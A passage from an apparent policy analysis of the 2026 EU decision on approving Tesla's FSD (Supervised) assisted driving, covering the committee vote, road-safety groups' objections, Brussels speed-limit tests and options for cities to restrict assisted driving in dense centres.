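| Offset | Speed | Stopping distance | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 28 m | Stopped |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 32 m | About 19 km/h |
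| 50% | 75 km/h | 52 m | About 63 km/h |

At the old maximum, the car would probably have killed the pedestrian. The new maximum removes most of that danger, but the car would still hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have narrowly missed. Sweden's transport administration had asked for the function to be removed altogether.

### The vote on 15 December

The committee discussed FSD at two earlier meetings without voting. Finland's transport agency had expected a vote in October. The Commission moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

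Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on 2 December that this is the first agenda to list a possible vote. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission was preparing a draft decision. The Commission said in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. Tesla had by then agreed to earlier attention warnings and to require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The speed condition does not affect city streets, where drivers can still keep their hands off the wheel.

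France's decision to vote yes has made approval more likely. France had been one of the most vocal critics, and at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form. In September it decided to run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance in France and quick attention to French drivers' feedback.

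Approval needs yes votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Even if France and all twelve countries that already allow the system vote yes, Tesla needs at least two more. The population requirement may be harder to meet, because most of the twelve are small and Germany, with almost a fifth of the EU's people, had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December. A country that allows the system may still vote against it, and in June Estonia had not decided how it would vote.

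A rejection would end every national approval six months later, including for people who already use the system. Some governments may hesitate to take the feature away from their own drivers. That gives the early recognitions some influence over the vote, although they were based on a single country's tests.

### Objections to how Europe is deciding

ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC complains that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could bring hands-off driving to every European city. Safety groups and researchers have no formal way to take part in the committee.

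ETSC also argues that the vote could change the rules for every carmaker, not just Tesla. Under Article 40 of the same law, if the EU authorises an exemption, the Commission must immediately start adapting the underlying rules, which here means proposing changes to UN Regulation 171. ETSC wrote to the Commission on 30 April to ask for public discussions, and for no vote until they had reached a consensus. It noted that Britain and Japan had also wanted to pause work on the UN rules until there was more experience with the systems already allowed.

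ETSC overstates how much the committee can do alone. Its members represent national governments, and pressure from some of those governments led Tesla to cut the speed offset and tighten its monitoring. The Commission can propose changes to the UN regulation but cannot adopt them by itself. Requiring consensus would let a few opponents block the vote indefinitely. ETSC has a stronger case when it complains about secrecy, because nobody outside the committee can check whether Tesla's changes were enough.

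ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) lists nine questions the group had sent to RDW. ETSC asked for the evidence that FSD improves safety beyond what emergency braking and lane-keeping already achieve, and for measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times. It asked how the car decides that a driver's hands are available, and whether the car detects a phone in one of them. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over days, weeks and months.

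The BlueCruise investigation showed why the question about phones matters. In its public explanation, RDW says that sensors check whether the driver's hands are available, but not how they check or how often they are wrong.

Tesla's dashboard fills a few of the gaps. It covers tests in eight European countries and includes night drives, which ETSC had also asked about. But tests by trained drivers cannot show how owners will behave once they are used to the system.

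ETSC also asked whether RDW had known about the American investigations into red lights and camera glare. RDW has not answered this directly in public, but has said that the American and European versions are not comparable. That would be a good answer for a fault specific to the American software. It is a weaker answer for glare because both versions rely on cameras, and RDW would need to show that the European version detects glare in time.

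The last objection concerns what happens after a crash. Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, which spent two years reconstructing the BlueCruise crashes. ETSC argues that if a Tesla killed a cyclist in Copenhagen, it is unclear who would lead an independent technical investigation or whether other countries would hear about it. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse safety reports for the countries that had adopted its approval. RDW replied that if something happened in one of those countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there.

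Contact between authorities is useful, but it is not an independent investigation, because RDW would be examining a system it had approved itself and the other country might lack the expertise to check its conclusions. A fault in the software could affect every car that runs it, which is why ETSC wants regulators to treat these crashes more like aviation accidents. In September ETSC and its partners urged the Commission to set up a European road safety agency. The EU could do that whatever happens on 15 December, but the agency would not be ready in time for the first crashes.

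### Mercedes keeps the driver's hands on the wheel

Mercedes-Benz has taken a different legal route to approval. On 20 November it announced German approval for MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, a Level 2 system that drives from door to door under the driver's supervision. The Milwaukee Sun reports that this was Germany's first approval under the new UN rules for driver assistance, which are due to take effect in January 2027. Those rules are almost certainly the 02 series. Mercedes therefore needed no Article 39 exemption and does not depend on the December vote. It can also offer the system in other countries that adopt the UN rules.

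Mercedes-Benz plans to give some customers in Stuttgart and Munich early access to its assisted driving system in late 2026, and to extend access to the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027. The company says the system changes lanes, turns at junctions and handles traffic lights in dense traffic. It uses ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors.

According to InsideEVs, whose reporter tried a prototype in San Francisco, the driver must hold the wheel at all times, which matches the 02 series' condition for towns. The reporter found the system so smooth that it took a while to realise it was on. This is good for comfort but worrying in a car that the driver has to supervise.

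Holding the wheel makes it harder for drivers to use a phone with both hands and lets them steer around a cyclist sooner. But when a pedestrian steps out, the driver usually has to brake, and ETSC points out that drivers have little chance of stopping a manoeuvre at a crossing unless their foot is already on the pedal. Neither Mercedes's rule nor Tesla's exemption requires drivers to keep it there.

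## Should cities restrict assisted driving in dense centres?

Within a week of the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD, owners were crossing central Amsterdam with their hands off the wheel, on narrow streets shared with trams, lorries, cargo bikes and tourists. As of early December 2026, no city, including Amsterdam, appears to have restricted assisted driving in its centre. The case for a restriction depends on how well drivers supervise these cars in town. Cities also have little legal power to impose one themselves.

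### Reactions in Amsterdam

Atlas News' *L074-PAISES BAJOS PRIMER COCHE AUTONOMO DE TESLA* (2026), a Reuters video script, describes a ride on 17 April with Kees Roelandschap, a Tesla owner and enthusiast. His car waited for cyclists before pulling away. When he demonstrated what happens if the driver stops watching, the car beeped, told him to drive manually and stopped. He said he had not yet encountered a difficult situation and asked, "What's the dangerous thing here?" He had been using the approved system for a week at most, too short a time to encounter many rare failures.

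Esther van Garderen, head of the Dutch Cyclists' Union (Fietsersbond), doubted that the software would understand Dutch cyclists, who weave through traffic and across each other's paths. She also expected drivers to do other things while the car drove, and was "not fully convinced that this in-between step is the right way". Her union does support some new technology in cars, and in *Smart mobility for a good cause* it asks for systems that force motor vehicles to keep to safe speeds.

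Other cyclists were divided. Paul ten Cate thought the cars would keep their distance and make cycling more pleasant. Nina Smiljanic thought they might be safe on a motorway, where everyone goes the same way, but was not convinced they would be safe on streets full of tourists.

The political argument has mostly been national. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused in June to pause or reopen the approval. Reuters had just reported that Tesla gave RDW safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading. In a parliamentary transcript on 1848.nl, an MP accuses Karremans of sounding like a salesman after he rode in a Tesla and called it "reassuring".

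Amsterdam's city government does not appear to have asked for a limit on assisted driving. It has concentrated on speed, and introduced a 30 km/h limit on most streets in December 2023. In its *Raadsinformatiebrief eerste indrukken 30km/u in de stad* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city put serious crashes at about three a day and expected the lower limit to prevent 20 to 30 per cent of them, or roughly 220 to 330 a year.

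Ordinary driving is also dangerous. Atlas News reports that 759 people died in Dutch traffic in 2025, up 6 per cent, mainly because of more crashes between cars and cyclists or pedestrians. FSD was not yet available to Dutch drivers.

### Tests on slow streets in Brussels

More detailed evidence comes from Brussels. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises tests by a Belgian road safety group on streets where pedestrians and cyclists are supposed to have priority.

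FSD broke the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h in those sections. A driver who responds in one second and brakes hard can stop within about 13 metres from 30 km/h and 23 metres from 44 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 44 km/h hits them at about 38 km/h.

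The car often detected the 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the displayed limit was wrong in 90 per cent of the zones. A driver who trusted the display would have had no reason to intervene.

In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, FSD drove too fast in 42 per cent of cases. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times. The group tested only six cycle streets, too few to estimate how often this happens. FSD did not show the correct speed limit on any of them.

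In the same tests, FSD was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. This fits with Roelandschap's experience. A car can be good at yielding to people in view and still be going too fast to stop for someone who steps out from behind a van.

The group sent its report to the Dutch and Flemish authorities on 7 September and asked them to re-examine their approvals. In early November, RDW approved changes requested by Tesla, including the cut in the maximum speed offset from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). That cut does not solve the problem in Brussels, because the car adds the offset to the limit it detects. If it detects a 50 km/h limit in a 30 km/h zone, a 10 per cent offset still allows 55 km/h.

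### Who could impose a limit

Cities can often set speed limits, close streets and keep out certain kinds of vehicle. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van Beantwoording*, for example, describes a planned zone closed to mopeds with exhaust emissions. Police can look up a moped's engine type from its number plate. They could use a plate to check whether a car has FSD, but not whether the driver has switched it on. A city acting alone would therefore have to ban every car with FSD or rely on police to spot drivers with their hands off the wheel.

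EU type-approval law sets the rules for the software. A member state generally cannot refuse to register an approved car because of how the manufacturer built it, and a city cannot override that. It is less clear whether a country could use its traffic laws to forbid drivers from using an approved function on certain streets. A manufacturer would probably argue that such a ban undermines the approval.

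Countries can refuse to recognise the Dutch approval while it is provisional. Flanders accepted it without limits on where drivers may use the system. BRF's *Flandern gibt grünes Licht für autonom fahrende Teslas im Normalverkehr* reports that the decision covers every road in Belgium.

EU-wide approval would remove that choice. France will vote for it, and Landymore reports that Germany's transport minister also supports it. Cities that want limits would do best to seek them as conditions of the EU decision. Tesla has already agreed to require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, and it could use a map to require the same in city centres. But cities have no vote on the committee, so they would have to persuade their national governments.

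EU law ties approval to a particular place much more closely for cars that need no driver than for those that do. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that EU type approval for fully automated vehicles covers only a fixed area or route, where national rules also apply. A Level 2 car can go anywhere because the law relies on its licensed driver. Local conditions therefore count for less with Level 2 cars, even though these cars depend more on a person's attention.

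The United States has a similar gap. Federal law stops states from setting their own safety standards for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers Level 2 driving as a whole, so states have some room to act. Cities usually have much less. Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, but the ban covers only vehicles that can do the entire driving task, which excludes Level 2. California cities cannot pass their own rules on matters the state vehicle code covers unless the code expressly allows it. Most American cities would need their state legislature to act first.

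China regulates Level 2, which it calls combined driver assistance, at national level. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Cities such as Shenzhen have their own rules on where more highly automated cars may drive, but the draft's technical requirements for Level 2 would apply nationwide. Claims Journal reported that Tesla began releasing its assisted driving software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026.

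### Six possible limits

The table shows the kinds of limit a city or its supporters could ask for and how each would work in the EU. "Approval rules" means either a condition of Tesla's exemption or a change to UN Regulation 171, which would apply to all manufacturers.

| Limit | How it would work | Who could impose it | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban in a zone | The car's map blocks the system inside a boundary, a method called geofencing | Approval rules; the city could propose the boundary | Software lock, tested before approval |
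| Hands on the wheel in towns | The car requires hands on the wheel in built-up areas | Approval rules | Steering-wheel sensor |
| Speed cap | The system cannot exceed the legal limit, or a lower one | The city sets the legal limit; approval rules make the system obey it | Software, plus ordinary speed cameras |
| No system-initiated turns | The driver starts or confirms every turn | Approval rules | Software, checked against the car's records |
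| Exclusion near schools | The system switches off near schools at set hours | Approval rules; the city supplies places and times | Software lock, tested before approval |
| Minimum monitoring quality | Only cars that pass an urban driver-monitoring test may use the system in town | Approval rules | Testing before approval and checks on cars in use |

A full ban is the only one of these options that ends the need for drivers to supervise the system throughout the zone. Ford's BlueCruise already restricts its hands-free mode to mapped motorways, so the technology to limit use by location exists. But a ban also removes any benefit of the system, and its boundary creates new problems.

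A hands-on rule would be the easiest to adopt, because the new UN rules for towns already include one and Mercedes-Benz has designed its system around it. The rule also makes two-handed phone use harder. However, it does little about drivers who see a pedestrian and wait for the car to brake. *Are autopilot vehicles really self-driving?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, also implies this limit.

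The evidence for a speed cap is better, because lower speed helps whether or not the driver is paying attention. It would also reduce the harm when the car fails to detect someone. Cities could publish digital maps of their speed limits to avoid the errors found in Brussels, and cars could use the lower limit when the map and the sign disagree. Police can already fine a speeding driver whichever system is on. A cap would be harder to justify if it slowed only assisted cars, because impatient drivers might overtake them.

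Requiring drivers to confirm each turn would give them a reason to look before the car crossed a cycle lane or pavement. But after a few hundred uneventful turns, some might confirm out of habit, without looking. The rule would also not protect pedestrians who cross while the car is going straight.

Cities have good reason to be stricter near schools, both because children are there and because the software makes errors there. In a 100-day road trial in Australia, FSD had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). A ban based on a timetable would need accurate data on term dates and hours, and the car would have to switch modes often. Requiring the car to slow down near every school at all hours would be simpler, and it would be safer if the timetable data were wrong.

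Minimum monitoring standards could reward manufacturers that watch drivers more carefully. Euro NCAP already grades assisted driving, and its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), published before FSD was approved in Europe, rated four cars "Very Good" and said Tesla and Volvo could do better. But its tests are designed for motorways and roads between towns. An urban test would have to include a driver holding a phone at the top of the wheel, where BlueCruise's camera missed it, and a driver who looks at the road but does not respond.

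### What happens at the edge of a zone

The car would have to prompt the driver to take over well before the boundary of a city centre, check that they had done so and stop safely if they had not. Simply switching the system off at the boundary would be unsafe.

Even then, some drivers might forget that they now had to brake. The risk grows with the number of boundaries. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year and passes four school zones on each would have 2,000 handovers to the driver. If one in 1,000 went wrong, that would mean about two failures a year, all near schools. A single boundary around the centre, crossed inwards on half of those trips, would lead to 250 handovers and one failure every four years.

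These numbers are invented, but they suggest that one large zone with clear boundaries is better than many small ones, and that limits that leave the automation on are better than ones that turn it off. If a driver misses a request to hold the wheel, the car can keep steering and braking while it repeats the request. When a speed cap begins, the car slows down without the driver having to do anything.

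If hundreds of cities drew zones with different rules, drivers would struggle to know what their car would do next, and manufacturers could reasonably object. A common EU format with only two or three types of zone would meet most of this objection. Speed limits and low-emission zones already vary from place to place, and loading a map into a car is easier than having drivers memorise it. An authority would also need to correct mistakes, given how often the car displayed the wrong speed limit in Brussels.

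### Is a supervised car safer than a driver alone?

Supporters of limits emphasise that drivers have little time to react on city streets and that supervising drivers responded later in the Leeds simulator. Opponents can reply that people driving manually have just as little time, and that the car can brake faster than either kind of driver. The car can do so only when it detects the pedestrian, so the disagreement is largely about how often it fails to, and how often the driver then intervenes in time.

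Suppose m is the share of dangerous encounters in which a manual driver hits someone, f is the share in which the automation fails to respond, and s is the share of those failures that the supervising driver misses. Assisted driving is safer in these encounters if

f × s < m

Take 100,000 encounters, and suppose that manual drivers hit someone in 100 of them.

| Automation fails | Driver misses | Collisions with assistance | Manual |
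|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 150 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 15 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 100 |

The 15 per cent is the share of silent failures in which drivers in the Guangzhou simulator did not take over. The other figures are invented. With the less reliable software, drivers miss too many failures, and the assisted car is more dangerous than a manually driven one. The assisted car with the better software is safer than manual driving even if its driver misses half the failures. Opponents of limits are therefore right that inattentive supervision alone does not make a system worse than manual driving.

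But nobody has published a reliable value of f for European city centres. The calculation also leaves out dangers that the automation creates, such as trying to pass a cyclist on a street where overtaking is illegal. Tesla's crash rates cannot settle the question for central Amsterdam either, because they are not adjusted for traffic density or scene complexity.

Opponents also argue that many drivers will use their phones whatever the rules are, and that a ban on assisted driving would leave them without help. This argument is serious because a ban could delay distraction warnings. Under current EU rules, a car without Level 2 engaged may wait six seconds before warning a distracted driver at most city speeds. But automatic emergency braking would stay on, and there is much better evidence that it protects pedestrians than that partial automation does. Manual driving also gives people more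 reason to look up. Stricter distraction warnings in all cars would help distracted drivers whether or not a city restricted automation.

Supporters of limits also argue that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to the risk. The owner chooses the system, reads the warnings and gets the convenience, while some of the risk falls on people who cannot tell that the system is on. Opponents can reply that pedestrians don't agree to share the street with tired or drunk drivers either. But cities and countries already restrict those drivers, and the lack of consent is a good reason to require evidence before adding a new risk. If the system prevented injuries, the same concern for people outside the car would count against a ban.

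In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to national ministers, ETSC asks countries not to recognise the approval until there is credible safety evidence from Dutch roads. It says driver monitoring can reduce overreliance, but nothing yet shows that monitoring eliminates it. ETSC says it does not object to the technology in principle.

Some country has to collect the evidence on its own streets, and if every other country waited for results from the Netherlands, the Dutch would bear all the risk. A better approach would be to restrict assisted driving in some city centres for a fixed period, allow it in comparable ones, and publish a record of every injury to a pedestrian or cyclist in both groups. The trial would have to cover many cities to detect anything but a large difference in injuries.

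### Allowing only cars that need no supervisor

A stricter alternative is to keep Level 2 out of dense centres and admit only vehicles that can drive there without human help. The European Cyclists' Federation offers one reason for this, saying that systems like FSD occupy "an uneasy middle ground of driver and vehicle responsibility", in a statement Landymore quotes from Momentum Mag. A Level 4 car removes that ambiguity because nobody inside has to notice a silent failure, and the company has to show that the car can deal with pedestrians by itself.

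The Dutch government already treats assistance systems, which keep the driver involved, separately from vehicles that do all the driving. In the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), the minister describes the arrival of fully automated vehicles as a fundamental change, unlike that of assistance systems. EU approval for fully automated vehicles is tied to an area or route, so it would also be easier to set conditions for them in a particular city centre.

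Cities may also have reason to limit driverless cars in dense centres. In *Whose streets?* (2026), the Clean Cities Campaign accepts that collision data suggest an automated vehicle may be safer than a human driver in an equivalent vehicle, but warns that robotaxis could add traffic and draw people away from public transport. It wants local authorities to decide how many of these vehicles operate, and how, where and when. It also suggests limiting robotaxis in city centres that have good public transport. Replacing supervised cars with the same number of robotaxis might reduce crashes, but trams and bicycles could reduce them further.

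A Level 4-only rule would not immediately end human supervision either, because companies usually test driverless cars with a person on board. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was a prototype being tested this way. A city would have to exempt such tests, preferably with trained operators, strict monitoring and limited speeds, or require companies to develop the cars somewhere with fewer pedestrians, where what they learn may not carry over to dense centres.

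As a less restrictive option, regulators could let a Level 2 car drive hands-off in a city centre only if it passed demanding tests with pedestrians and cyclists without any help from its driver. *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims*, from the Californian cycling group CalBike, suggests what to test, including whether the car can detect a rider in glare or rain, how it passes someone riding around a parked van, and what it does when it is uncertain. It also calls for companies to publish their pass and failure rates.

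The driver would still have to supervise, but as a backup rather than the only protection when the car meets an ordinary cyclist. Such tests could lower f and give regulators a rough estimate of it. A car that passed might still fail in rarer situations, and its driver would probably be less ready for those than someone supervising a car that often makes mistakes.
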